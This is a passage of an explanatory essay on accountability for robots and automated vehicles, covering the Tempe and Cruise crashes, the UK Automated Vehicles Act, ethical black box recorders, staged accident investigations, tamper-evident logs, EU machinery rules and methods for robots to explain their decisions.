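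Vasquez only partly fits Elish's concept, because she had some real control over the car. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the *Arizona State Law Journal*, questions whether anyone in her position could respond instantly, but an attentive driver would not have had to. When the police drove the same car towards the spot at night, at walking pace, the officer at the wheel could see a person standing there from 194 metres away. Vasquez could have braked, and she was breaking a rule she knew.

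The limited reach of the punishment does fit. Managers at Uber had decided to rely on a lone operator, give her no early alert and check on her rarely, and no court examined those decisions. Uber did answer for them in other ways. It had to explain itself to the NTSB, the governor of Arizona suspended its testing within eight days, and it later changed the software. In Bovens's terms, though, the NTSB is an incomplete forum. It questioned Uber closely and published a severe judgement, but it cannot punish anyone, and federal law keeps its accident reports out of civil suits for damages. Polk could have brought Uber before a court, but a prosecutor who decides against charges does not have to explain that decision in as much detail as an NTSB report provides.

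### Settling in advance who must answer

Designers and lawmakers can make such outcomes less likely by deciding who will have to answer before any harm occurs. The simplest measure is to require every robot to have a named organisation with the money and authority to put things right. An injured person then has one organisation to approach, and it can recover its costs from whichever supplier was at fault. This measure alone does not settle who inside the organisation must act, or what happens if it goes bankrupt.

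A visible identifier links a robot in the street to the organisation responsible for it, as a number plate does for a car. It works best with a public register, since a company's name painted on a robot goes out of date when the company sells the robot. Someone whom a robot has just knocked over may not have time to read the number. Even with the number, investigators need evidence from an event recorder or witnesses to establish who was at fault.

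A map of duties among suppliers shows who is responsible for what behind the named organisation. *The Dawn of the AI Robots* (Tóth, Caruana and colleagues, 2022) argues that as robots take more decisions and more is morally at stake, accountability spreads until designers, users, industry bodies and governments all share it. The paper offers a conceptual framework and does not study real disputes, but the confusion it describes does occur. According to HRI Value Compass, research on robots in schools finds it unclear whether teachers or manufacturers answer for maintenance and updates.

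A useful map would list each foreseeable dangerous failure and state who must prevent it, who must notice it and who must explain it afterwards. For the Tempe car, one entry would have been emergency braking while Uber's software was driving. Volvo's braking system was off and Uber's was restricted, so the map would have listed only the operator. That might have led someone to ask whether one person on a late shift was enough. After the crash, Uber resolved the technical conflict between the two systems by changing its radars' frequency and working with Volvo to rank the braking commands. But a map covers only the failures that people think of, and few engineers would have listed a classifier that discards a pedestrian's earlier positions.

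### The UK's Automated Vehicles Act

Parliament wrote several of these ideas into the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, which covers self-driving vehicles in Great Britain. Under the Act, the Secretary of State may authorise a vehicle that can travel "autonomously", safely and legally. A vehicle travels autonomously when equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. The safety standard must aim for vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

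Every authorisation must have an authorised self-driving entity at all times, a person (in practice likely a company) with general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle continues to meet the test. The entity must be of good repute, financially sound and competent, and it is listed in a public register. If a vehicle can travel without anyone on board who is ready to drive, a licensed operator must also oversee the journey and is responsible for detecting and responding to problems on the way.

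These provisions follow Bovens's model closely, with the Secretary of State as the forum. The Secretary of State can demand information from the company and require it to produce staff for questioning, including former staff and people who work abroad. The power to question people abroad matters because remote supervisors may never have been to Britain. Failing to supply the information is an offence. If a vehicle commits a traffic infraction, the Secretary of State can suspend or withdraw the authorisation.

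Part 2 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* also gives the "user-in-charge" an immunity that seems designed to prevent moral crumple zones. A user-in-charge is someone who sits in an authorised vehicle and could take control, but is not driving because the automated feature is engaged. This person commits no offence through the way the vehicle drives. The immunity ends if the vehicle has signalled the user to take over and the time allowed has run out. That time must be long enough for the user to prepare and take control, whereas in Tempe the alert came 0.2 seconds before the impact. The vehicle must also cope safely if the user does not respond. If it fails to do so and an offence results, the user keeps the immunity.

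Users remain answerable for what they still control. For example, they can commit an offence by engaging the feature when the vehicle is obviously in a dangerous state, or by tampering with the vehicle so that it drives itself where it isn't authorised to. It is a separate offence to use a road vehicle with nobody in a position to control it, unless an authorised feature is engaged and a licensed operator oversees the journey. The maximum penalty is two years in prison, or life if the vehicle kills someone.

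Most of this is not yet in operation. The Secretary of State cannot authorise any vehicle until both Houses of Parliament have approved a statement of safety principles, and the consultation on those principles ran until 9 September 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). One part of the Act, on permits for automated passenger services such as driverless taxis, came into force on 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026*. In its *Automated Vehicles Act implementation programme*, the government aims to put the whole Act into effect in 2027. Carrilho still gave that target in a September 2026 summary for the website Net Zero Compare.

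Even if fully in force, the Act would not have protected Vasquez. Her job was to monitor the road so that she could intervene immediately, and a car monitored in this way does not count as travelling autonomously under the Act. A backup driver in a test car is therefore not a user-in-charge and remains a driver under ordinary law. The same is true of people using driver assistance that requires them to keep watching the road. The immunity covers only people who are allowed to look away, so it excludes those who must stay alert even though they seldom have to intervene.

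When a car has no user-in-charge, blame could also shift to people in the control room. The Act makes the licensed operator responsible as an organisation, but regulations may require companies to nominate an individual to be responsible for the information they give the government. That individual must consent, but may have no authority over the engineers whose work the information describes.

The scheme also covers only certain machines and certain wrongs. A hospital robot or a warehouse humanoid has no equivalent of the authorised self-driving entity. The powers to question companies and suspend vehicles belong to the Secretary of State, so an injured person cannot use them to make a company explain itself, though they can sue, for instance under product liability law. The grounds for suspension are breaches of requirements, traffic infractions and failures of the self-driving test. If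 a vehicle waits lawfully and safely but blocks a wheelchair user's way, the Secretary of State may have no reason to question the company.

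## Records: keeping evidence of what a robot did

A city official investigating the complaint about the blocked ramp needs to know why the robot stopped, how long it stood there and when the supervisor noticed. Traceability means that people can reconstruct events afterwards and link them to decisions, components and people. Investigators could reconstruct the Tempe crash to within a fraction of a second because Uber's test car had stored each classification it made of Elaine Herzberg. Few families could do the same if a care robot failed to raise the alarm after a fall. They would depend on the manufacturer's goodwill, as Winfield, Winkle and colleagues observe in *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020), and the manufacturer might not know what happened either.

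### The ethical black box

In *The case for an ethical black box* (2017), Alan Winfield, a roboticist, and Marina Jirotka, a computer scientist, proposed that every robot carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. It would continuously store the robot's sensor readings and internal status. UWE Bristol's *Robots. What could possibly go wrong?*, an outline of the research project that followed, adds that the law should require one. The word "ethical" refers to the duty to fit the recorder, which makes no moral judgements itself.

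Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, published a draft open standard for robots that interact with people. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot affect how the robot behaves. The draft specifies three types of record:

- A single metadata record identifies the robot, its manufacturer and a responsible person, with contact details.
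- A single "data data" record states how many operational records the memory holds and gives the dates of the oldest and newest.
- Robot data records fill the rest of the memory. They can hold motor commands and actual positions, sensor readings, camera images, sound, users' commands and the robot's decisions.

Every record has a date and a time in milliseconds. Robot data records also include the time on the robot's own clock, because the two times may differ. The draft suggests storing movements and short-range sensor readings every two seconds, camera images every ten seconds, and commands whenever someone gives one. Once the memory is full, each new record overwrites the oldest. In the draft's example, an image is about 300 kilobytes. At that size, a day's images take up about 2.7 gigabytes, so a 16-gigabyte memory would hold about six days of records.

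The recorder stores a decision as a numerical code, with an optional reason in words. In the draft's example, it stores the code 0020 with the reason "obstacle detected" when a small wheeled robot turns left. The manufacturer or operator chooses what each code means, so an outsider needs the list of codes as well as the log.

*A Draft Open Standard for an Ethical Black Box* (Winfield, 2022) presents a first version for comment, and its requirements are too loose for its purpose. The draft makes only the time stamps, the record's size and a checksum compulsory in robot data records, so a recorder that stored the time every two seconds and nothing about the robot would apparently conform. The operator's name is also optional, although an injured person may need it more than the manufacturer's. Winfield acknowledged that the draft was incomplete and covered only the data and their format. It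 has no rule about who may read the data.

Two seconds is also a long interval for a fast machine. In Tempe, 5.6 seconds passed between the first detection of Herzberg and the impact, so a recorder on this schedule would have captured two or three moments and had an even chance of missing the one-second suppression of braking. The interval is only a suggestion, probably a reasonable one for a slow indoor robot, and a manufacturer could log every decision as it occurs. In *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue*, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) list the ethical black box among reusable designs for AI systems and regard choosing what to record as the hard part.

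### How far back a recorder reaches

Aircraft have carried flight recorders since 1958, and cars and automated vehicles now have recorders too. These recorders differ greatly in how much time they cover. Winfield and colleagues say a car's recorder can hold as little as 30 seconds of data, but US rules long required even less.

| Recorder | What it stores | How far back it reaches |
|---|---|---|
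| Aircraft flight data recorder | More than 1,000 measurements on a modern aircraft, continuously | 17 to 25 hours |
| Car event data recorder, United States | Speed, braking and similar data around a crash | 5 seconds before the crash under the older rule, 20 seconds under a rule adopted in December 2024 |
| Recorder for automated driving, UN Regulation 157 | Time-stamped events, such as the system switching on or asking the driver to take over | A recommended 2,500 events, or about six months of use |
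| Recorder for autonomous vehicles, California | Data from the vehicle's sensors | 30 seconds before a collision, which the manufacturer keeps for three years |
| Ethical black box, 2022 draft | Whatever the manufacturer selects from the optional fields | As far as the memory allows |

The recording periods suit different questions. An air accident may begin with a fault hours before the crash, whereas a car's recorder is meant to show what the car and driver did just before impact. The UN recorder can show whether a person or the system was driving on a given day months ago, which matters if the driver's liability depends on it.

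A crash recorder would not have helped the wheelchair user, because it saves data when it senses a collision or a sudden change of speed, and the robot on the ramp was standing still. An event log based on the UN model, with an entry for every long stop, would be more suitable. The entries take up little storage, so an operator could keep them for the months in which complaints may arrive.

### Testing the recorder on staged accidents

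Winfield and Jirotka's project, RoboTIPS, tested whether investigators could use such a log. The team staged accidents with real robots and volunteers, then asked investigators who had not seen the accidents to work out what had happened. The investigators interviewed the people involved and examined the recorder's data.

In 2020, Winfield and colleagues worked through an imaginary investigation of the project's first scenario, in which Rose, an elderly woman, falls at home and her care robot wanders about without calling for help. Rose remembers slipping from a chair and nothing afterwards. A paramedic saw the robot moving aimlessly. The investigators learn from the recorder's 24 hours of data that the robot kept losing its connection to the hub linking the sensors in Rose's flat. Its own sensors were producing errors, almost certainly because a cleaner had repeatedly wiped them with disinfectant,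 as the housing complex required. The robot had noticed the lost connection and asked for help aloud, but only Rose was there to hear it, and she probably did not understand the problem.

The investigators then draw a graph of causes, counting one event as a cause of another if the second would not have happened without the first. The graph shows that the robot did not cause the fall. It also shows that every way of raising the alarm relied on the same hub, so the alarm bracelet that Rose had forgotten to put on would have failed too. The team recommends a second communication channel and alerts that go to a maintenance engineer instead of Rose.

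This illustration is persuasive, but the same people invented the accident and the evidence. The staged version is a better test, though it gives less detail. In April 2022 the team ran a pilot with Pepper, a humanoid robot on wheels. Winkle, Jirotka and colleagues (2020), in *What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*, had planned to recruit a neighbour and a paramedic from outside robotics, but colleagues from the Bristol Robotics Laboratory played all five roles in the pilot. Two investigators from Oxford correctly deduced what part the robot had played. Winfield withheld their detailed findings to avoid spoiling a repeat with other volunteers. The full event followed in July and also produced a correct result, according to RoboTIPS (2025).

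In June 2023 the team used a scenario in which a girl becomes unhealthily attached to a robot dog, and a software virus then changes the dog's behaviour. For ethical reasons they staged only the investigation. RoboTIPS reports that the investigators identified the cause of the misbehaviour from testimony and the recorder's data.

The third case, in February 2024, is the best documented. Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024), in *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, describe a warehouse worker, Paul, who wears a powered frame on his arms to lift boxes. He and his supervisor, Mike, scuffle, and Mike falls and hurts his back. Paul ignores advice to take a break and keeps lifting alone. A box falls on his face, and he is found unconscious.

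The recorder was designed to store 12 values once a second. Six came from sensors that detect electrical activity in the upper-arm muscles and from the resulting commands to the motors. The other six were the position, turning force and temperature of each elbow. On the day, a fault prevented the recorder from capturing the muscle data.

| Question | Testimony | Data in the log | Investigators' conclusion |
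|---|---|---|---|
| Did Paul push Mike? | Mike said that Paul had used the exoskeleton's strength to push him. Paul denied it. | No movement of the exoskeleton's arms at the time, and no muscle data | Perhaps not, with low confidence |
| Why did the box hit Paul? | Paul said that the exoskeleton had stopped responding. His manager thought that Paul was upset and had made a wrong movement. | All values dropped to zero | The exoskeleton lost power, with high confidence |

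The second answer was correct, because the team had planned the power cut. Without the log, the manager's explanation might well have been accepted, and Paul would have taken the blame for a machine that froze under load, like the operators in Elish's moral crumple zones. The investigators did criticise him for working unsupervised. They also recommended that the manufacturer add a safeguard against freezing and an alarm for failed muscle sensors.

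The zeros could surely mean a broken recorder just as well as a power loss, although Winfield and colleagues call them unambiguous evidence of the latter. The recorder had already failed to capture the muscle data that day, and investigators of a real accident would not have the script to check their answer against. Winfield and colleagues report that the same concern led to a suggestion at the debriefing that the recorder should write a regular "heartbeat" entry to confirm that the robot is on and working.

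The investigators found the muscle and control data hard to interpret and wished they had had an exoskeleton expert on the team. In retrospect, they would have looked at the log before the interviews so they could ask sharper questions. But they also saw a danger in this, because a log can be persuasive even when it records only part of what happened.

These exercises show that a competent investigator can reach a correct answer in a day by combining a log with testimony. They don't show how much the log adds, since no second team investigated the same accident without it. Winfield (2024), in *New paper*, reports that Carl Macrae led the investigation in all three simulations. Macrae is an authority on accident investigation and also helped to write the framework under test. The project had planned to stage a driverless-car accident as well, but the three cases it did stage involved no public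 street and no bystander who had never heard of the robot.

### What a record proves about a learned model

A hand-written planner decides by comparing penalties, so a log that stores them can contain the actual reason the planner stopped a robot. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) proposes that robots that reason about ethics should record the internal states of that reasoning. This is feasible in one design the paper describes, where a program ranks principles such as "do no harm" and chooses the action that violates them least.

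A vision-language-action model has no such ranking to copy into the log, and investigators could not read a reason from its stored internal numbers. If the log contains the words "obstacle detected", another program or the model itself generated them, and they may not describe what made the robot stop. Explanations that a robot gives to the people around it have the same weakness.

Investigators can still learn a lot by replaying the decision. If they have the exact inputs, model version and any random numbers the model used, they can check whether it produces the logged movement again. They can then remove the people from the camera image and see whether the robot would have driven on, which is the same test of causes as in Rose's case. This can show that the people at the top of the ramp changed what the robot did, but not whether the model responded to them as people or to their shadow.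 Finding that out would take many more altered images, and the answer might hold only for this ramp.

Replay requires a much fuller record than the draft standard suggests. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) treats a model's complete inputs as necessary for reconstructing an incident, and recommends separate logs for each component. At the image size used above, a model that acts on ten images a second would generate about 265 gigabytes a day. Developers of humanoids want data on this scale for their own work. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) recommends recording the sensor data, ideally without loss, the controller's variables and the state of the behaviour software, so that engineers can study a failure without the stress of a live run. In daily use, a robot could hold the last minute in full, which takes less than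 200 megabytes, and save it when something goes wrong.

Investigators also need proof of which version of the model was running. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) notes that the EU's AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, points towards such proof but does not define how to provide it. The draft standard for the ethical black box makes the robot's version number optional and allows only one metadata record. After an update, the log could therefore still contain the robot's earlier movements but no longer identify the software that produced them.

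### Detecting a forged log

Even a complete log is weak evidence if the company under investigation could have edited it. Under the draft standard, the recorder uses a non-cryptographic function to compute a short number, called a checksum, from each record. The checksum reveals accidental damage, such as corruption from a failing memory chip, but someone who alters a record on purpose can compute a new checksum to match.

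A hash chain makes forgery harder. A hash function H turns data of any length into a number of fixed length. If the function is cryptographic, nobody can feasibly find different data that give the same number. Each entry's hash covers the new record and the previous hash,

h(i) = H(h(i−1), record(i)),

so a change to one entry alters every later hash.

Real hashes are too long to work out by hand, so this example uses a toy function, H, which multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds 13 times the new record and keeps the last three digits. Each record is the time of an event on the ramp, in minutes and seconds after noon, so 410 means 12:04:10. The chain starts from 0. The supervisor responded after two minutes, but the company wants the records to show 30 seconds.

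| Entry | True record | Hash in the true chain | Record after forgery | Hash in the forged chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Robot stops | 410 | 13 × 410 = 5,330, so 330 | 410 | 330 |
| 2. Supervisor responds | 610 | 7 × 330 + 13 × 610 = 10,240, so 240 | 440 | 7 × 330 + 13 × 440 = 8,030, so 030 |
| 3. Robot moves off | 625 | 7 × 240 + 13 × 625 = 9,805, so 805 | 625 | 7 × 30 + 13 × 625 = 8,335, so 335 |

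If the company changes only the record, anyone who recalculates the second hash gets 030 where the log has 240. If it recalculates the whole chain, the log is consistent again and ends in 335. Only someone who holds the original final value, 805, can then detect the forgery. The robot should therefore send its latest hash at short intervals to somebody outside the company, such as the city's permit office. The office learns nothing about the street from the hash, but the company can no longer rewrite the records it covers without risking detection. With three-digit hashes, a forger could soon find false records that also end in 805. No practical way to do this is publicly known for a standard function such as SHA-256, whose hashes have 256 binary digits.

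The chain does not detect events that the robot never recorded. If the software leaves out the supervisor's response, the chain goes directly from 330 to 435, since 7 × 330 + 13 × 625 = 10,435, and every check succeeds. The checks also succeed when a record is false from the beginning. In the example log that accompanies the draft standard, a command to run has a time stamp almost eleven seconds earlier than the record before it, evidently by mistake, and a hash chain would have preserved that mistake.

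A company can also delete the newest entries before it sends their hash, or keep two chains and show them to different authorities. Sending hashes often limits how much the company can delete, and authorities can expose a double chain by comparing the hashes they receive. Numbered heartbeat entries would reveal that a recorder had been off, but not that the robot's software had skipped an embarrassing event while the heartbeats continued. To detect that kind of omission, investigators need a source the company doesn't control, such as a bystander's video.

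*AUDITA* (2026) presents a certified record as the successor to the ethical black box, for systems in which several autonomous agents act on behalf of different parties. It uses ledger techniques to calculate how far each party contributed to a harm. Certification can protect the data used in that calculation from later changes, but the result could still understate the contribution of a party whose agent never logged its mistake.

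### The Cruise accident

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). Its cameras recorded the sequence, and Cruise employees had seen the dragging on video by the next morning.

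That day Cruise met officials from several agencies. California's Department of Motor Vehicles later said that Cruise had shown it footage only up to the first stop, and that the department had learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had played the whole video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that the staff had intended to rely on the video to show the dragging and had not pointed it out, but that a poor internet connection had disrupted the video in some of the meetings. Cruise also omitted the dragging from its written report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal vehicle safety regulator.

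The Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. In 2024 Cruise agreed to a $1.5 million civil penalty over its reports to the federal regulator. It also admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report, and accepted a $500,000 fine. Both payments were for the reporting, not the injury. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service that December.

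Cruise decided which part of the evidence to describe and how to present it, and officials had to base their first judgement on that. A hash chain would not have helped, because the problem was not an altered recording. A better rule would require the operator to immediately hand over the complete recording, from a fixed time before the collision until rescuers have reached the injured person. Officials could then watch it on their own equipment, though they would still need the staff and the patience to keep watching after the accident appears to be over.

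### The EU's Machinery Regulation

For many robots other than cars, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, will make some records compulsory. It replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027, as van der Zwaan (2026) notes in an article for manufacturers. Annex III sets out the health and safety requirements that a machine must meet, including three on records:

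| What the machine must record | Retention period |
|---|---|
| Evidence of any intervention in its software, legitimate or not, and of changes to the software or its configuration | None stated in this clause |
| A log of interventions and of the versions of safety software that anyone uploads after the machine has gone on the market | Five years after the upload |
| Data on the safety-related decisions of software-based safety systems, if the machine has fully or partly "self-evolving" behaviour and operates with varying autonomy | One year after collection |

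The five-year log should help investigators establish which safety software was running. But the five-year and one-year records are kept only to show that the machine conforms to Annex III, and the manufacturer has to produce them only when a competent national authority makes a reasoned request. These clauses give the wheelchair user no right to see them. Under new EU product liability rules that apply from 9 December 2026, a court might order their disclosure in a claim for damages.

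Even an authority with access might learn little about the ramp, because the one-year duty concerns software that performs a safety function. That probably includes the safety layer's refusal to move, but not the choice of route or the supervisor's delay. It is also debatable whether a network that developers train once and then freeze counts as self-evolving.

The regulation doesn't apply to motor vehicles that fall under the EU's separate approval rules, or to machinery specially designed for the police or the military. It also excludes household appliances already covered by certain laws on electrical and radio equipment. A police robot may therefore have no logging duty under the regulation, and whether a care robot like Rose's has one could depend on whether it counts as a household appliance.

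### Recorders in homes and workplaces

A recorder good enough to explain Rose's fall also stores a great deal about the people in her flat. In the imagined investigation, it holds 24 hours of location data for Rose and anyone else there, including the cleaner, whose employer could use the data to time her work. Similarly, a warehouse manager could use muscle activity logged by an exoskeleton to see which workers tire first.

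Existing products give people reason to worry about where such data go. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025) found that the Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid, sent data about its physical state and surroundings to servers in China every 300 seconds without its users' knowledge. An accident recorder is a different system, but people who accept one in their home also have to trust its manufacturer not to send data elsewhere without telling them.

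Defenders of recorders can reply that a robot could keep only the last minute of data unless someone raises an alarm, so nearly everything it sees at home would be deleted. This works well for collisions but badly for harm that develops slowly. Rose's investigators needed a full day of data to see the connection dropping and returning, and a child's attachment to a robot dog takes even longer to develop. The most helpful records in Rose's case, though, were the lost connections, the sensor errors and the robot's own requests for help, none of which requires a picture of her. A recorder could therefore keep records of technical faults for weeks and delete images after a minute.

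Local storage keeps the data off the manufacturer's servers but leaves it with whoever has the robot. In a warehouse, that is the employer, who may be under investigation. Encryption can help if an independent body holds the key, because the employer then cannot read the data. The recorder can add an entry to the hash chain each time somebody opens the data. It can also delete an image without breaking the chain if the chain covers only the image's hash and the recorder keeps that hash.

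Somebody trustworthy has to hold the key, however, and for most robots there is no obvious candidate. In 2020 Winfield and colleagues knew of no equivalent to an air accident investigation agency for robots that work among people, and they doubted that Britain's regulators of care and workplace safety had the expertise.

How people may use the data matters as much as who holds it. In aviation, information from a safety investigation generally cannot be used to punish individuals or support legal claims, so that staff will speak openly. A similar rule might reassure the cleaner, but it would also prevent Paul from using the log to claim compensation for the power failure. *AUDITA* is meant to provide one record for both safety investigations and legal inquiries. For robots at work, it seems fairer to bar employers from using the recorder's data for discipline or performance reviews, but to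 let an injured worker use it against the employer or manufacturer.

The main difficulty with pavement robots is that a complaint may arrive after the data have been deleted. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* recommends that developers keep complete logs for a default period, and longer when an incident needs further investigation. It also suggests using redacted logs in incident reports. A city could let anyone extend the period by reporting the robot's number and the time of the incident. The wheelchair user could then preserve the evidence from the ramp without getting access to footage of everyone else there.

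## Explanation: what a robot should tell different people

The wheelchair user on the ramp needs to know within seconds whether the robot is about to move, while a log may help a city official weeks later. Publishing the log would make the incident transparent, but an explanation has to be information that a particular person can understand and use. A table of motor commands doesn't explain the stop to a passer-by as "People are standing at the top of the ramp" does. An explanation also differs from a justification, which shows that the reasons for an action were good. The robot may correctly explain why it stopped even if the ramp was the wrong place to stop.

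*Design for Values for Social Robot Architectures*, by Dignum, Dignum and colleagues, proposes that robots represent values and social norms explicitly, so that they can justify their choices as well as explain them. Such a robot could cite the norm it followed, such as keeping a metre away from pedestrians. The people who chose that norm would have to answer whether it should outweigh keeping a ramp clear.

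### IEEE standard 7001

Engineers can test for transparency only if somebody has defined degrees of it. IEEE (2022), a professional association of engineers, did this in its standard 7001-2021. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft standard, whose wording may differ from the final version. The draft defines transparency as the transfer of honest information about the causes of an action in a form that is meaningful to the recipient. This definition covers explanation as well as the availability of data.

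The draft distinguishes five groups of people, because information that helps one may be useless to another.

| Group | What they might ask about the ramp | Examples of what the draft requires |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Why is my lunch late? | A manual, or a function that answers "why did you just do that?" |
| The public and bystanders | Is it about to move, and is it filming me? | The robot identifies itself as a machine, and the operator explains what data it collects |
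| Safety certifiers | Did anyone test it on ramps? | A description of the system and of how the maker validated it |
| Accident investigators | What happened, in what order? | A recorder and a time-stamped log |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | Did the company consider wheelchair users before the launch? | An ethical risk assessment and, at a higher level, audit trails |

Each group has its own scale from 0 to 5. For every level, an assessor checks whether the robot demonstrably has the required property. Designers can also use the scales to specify which levels a robot must reach before they build it.

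Suppose the delivery robot is a low box on wheels that flashes a light and sounds a tone before it moves. The company's website explains what the cameras store. The robot logs its sensor readings, orders and motor commands in the manufacturer's own format. It also notes the cause of every long stop and keeps a minute of video from around that time. The bystander requirements in this table come from Winfield and colleagues' example of a fictional hospital vacuum cleaner.

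| Group and level | Requirement | Does the robot meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Bystander 1 | The robot is recognisably a machine, and lights and sounds indicate what it is doing | Yes |
| Bystander 2 | Physical cues show where the sensors are, and the public can find out what data the robot stores and why | No, because nothing marks the cameras |
| Investigator 1 | A recorder can play back the situation around the robot before and during an accident | Yes |
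| Investigator 2 | A log holds sensor inputs, user commands and motor outputs with dates and times | Yes |
| Investigator 3 | The log follows an open or industry standard and includes high-level decisions | No |
| Investigator 4 | The log also gives the reasons for those decisions | Only for long stops |
| Investigator 5 | The designers supply tools for visualising the log | No |

The robot scores 1 for bystanders and 2 for investigators. The investigator levels are cumulative, so the robot gets no credit for recording the causes of long stops while its log is in a private format. If the manufacturer adopted a shared format and logged every high-level decision with its reason, the investigator score would rise to 4. Stickers marking the cameras would raise the bystander score to 2 at little cost.

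None of this would let the wheelchair user find out why the robot has stopped. The draft places the "why did you just do that?" function at level 3 of the users' scale, and the requirements for the public that Winfield and colleagues describe cover identification, warnings and data collection. That suits a household robot, whose user is usually the person in front of it, but the user of a pavement delivery robot is the customer waiting elsewhere.

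A robot complies with the draft if it reaches level 1 for a single group, so one with a printed manual and nothing for bystanders would pass. Winfield and colleagues warn that just claiming compliance would be misleading, and they want the scores for all five groups reported. Under the draft, an ethical risk assessment determines which level is adequate. In the vacuum cleaner example, the designers decide that investigators don't need levels 4 and 5 because the machine has few behaviours and does not learn. By the same reasoning, a pavement robot that runs on a learned model should probably reach both levels for investigators.

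### Reading reasons from a program

In 2021, Winfield and colleagues considered robots that answer "why" questions to be beyond the state of the art. Researchers have since built several kinds, which differ in whether their answers draw on what caused the action or on a story composed afterwards.

If a hand-written program chose the action, software can read the reasons from that program. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) does this for agents programmed with goals, beliefs and preferences. The program is a tree in which goals branch into options, each with a condition. To explain an action, the software collects the goals above it in the tree, the relevant conditions that held or failed, and the preferences used to choose between the remaining options.

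A full explanation can be long. In Winikoff's example, an agent that wants coffee fetches its own staff card, and the explanation contains six items. If the user asks why it fetched its own card *instead of a colleague's*, only two remain: its own card was available, and the agent prefers it.

If someone asks why the robot stopped on the ramp instead of reversing, the answer might be that there was a person behind the robot. If they ask why it waited instead of asking the people to move, the answer might be that its program ranks waiting above speaking. The second answer is more useful for accountability because a person chose that ranking and can be asked to justify it.

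These explanations are causally tied to the action because they cite the conditions and preferences the program used to choose it. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (2025) applies the idea to behaviour trees, a common way of programming robots. Its method builds a causal model from the tree's structure and searches for changes that would have led to a different decision. But an explanation can report the robot's belief accurately and still be false, because if the perception network mistook a shadow for a pedestrian, the explanation will mention a pedestrian. Yang and colleagues list a requirement that doesn't apply to AI without a body, which is to disclose the state of the hardware. Here that might mean adding that the camera lens was dirty.

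### Testing causes in a simulator

An investigator might replay a robot's decision with a logged camera image changed, and a simulator allows the same kind of test. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) connects a language model to a driving simulator. The model can remove a vehicle, add one, or make a vehicle turn at a chosen moment. The simulator then shows how the other vehicles respond, and after several rounds the model writes an explanation.

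One study tested five language models on ten driving scenarios. Giving the models access to a simulator improved the perceived correctness of their explanations by at least 7.7%, and for four of the models it improved predictions of the vehicle's goal by 23%. Another language model did the judging, so the study doesn't show that people would understand the vehicle better.

The software composes such an explanation after the event, but it has tested the causes it names in a simulator. The reliability of these tests depends on the simulator's accuracy. If the simulated pedestrians behave differently from real ones, the explanation may be correct for the simulation but wrong for the real street.

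### Narrating logs and images

The easiest way to explain a robot's decision is to give a language model the robot's data and ask it for a reason. In *Trust Through Transparency* (2025), one network writes a caption for the robot's camera image, and a language model uses the caption to describe the robot's surroundings and explain its decision. The system also displays a heatmap of the image regions that most influenced the caption, which may not be the regions that influenced the robot's movement.

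How much the narrator can explain depends on its input. *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026) sets up a user study of a robotic guide dog with three versions of this input. The first covers only obstacles, the second adds navigation information such as turns, and the third also includes a longer history of camera frames so that the explanation doesn't leave out an obstacle.

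*HEXAR* (Love, Gebellí and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such explanations are true. The researchers arranged 20 situations for a TIAGo, a wheeled home robot with an arm, so they knew the cause of each one, such as obstacles in its path or a charging cable that disabled navigation. They used three versions of each task and asked three questions about each run, so every method had to produce 180 explanations. Three of the researchers marked the explanations without knowing which method had produced each one.

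| Method | Names the true cause | Contains a false statement | Correct on both counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One language model reads all the logs | 73% | 28% | 66% |
| Five specialised explainers answer, and a language model merges the answers | 92% | 32% | 67% |
| Software selects one of the five explainers (HEXAR) | 97% | 7% | 93% |

Extra information made the explanations worse. When the robot was charging, the merged version gave the right cause but then also reported a fault in the robot's plan that did not exist. HEXAR was also the fastest, averaging 1.7 seconds compared with 7.9 for the single model.

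The comparison probably favors HEXAR, because its designers also chose the faults used in it. All three methods used a fairly small language model that runs on a home computer, and a stronger one might make fewer mistakes. The design also relies on separate modules for speech, navigation and planning, each with its own explainer, and a single vision-language-action model isn't divided this way.

### When the model writes its own reasons

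Some vision-language-action models write out their reasoning before they produce a movement. That text might cause the movement or only accompany it.

Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, tested whether a model's written reasoning affects what it does. In their test at the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, they kept the model and the camera image the same but replaced the reasoning with a wrong text. The model's score for choosing the right direction, which penalises both missed and mistaken choices, fell from 72.14% to 11.84%. Reversing only the direction words in the model's own text had almost the same effect. The text therefore helped determine the direction, but it had much less influence on the exact path, where the average error grew only from 1.83 to 2.00 metres. Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, showed that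 the right text can also correct behaviour. In ten simulated tasks with a wrong instruction, supplying the correct reasoning raised a robot arm's success rate from 11.5% to 59.3%.

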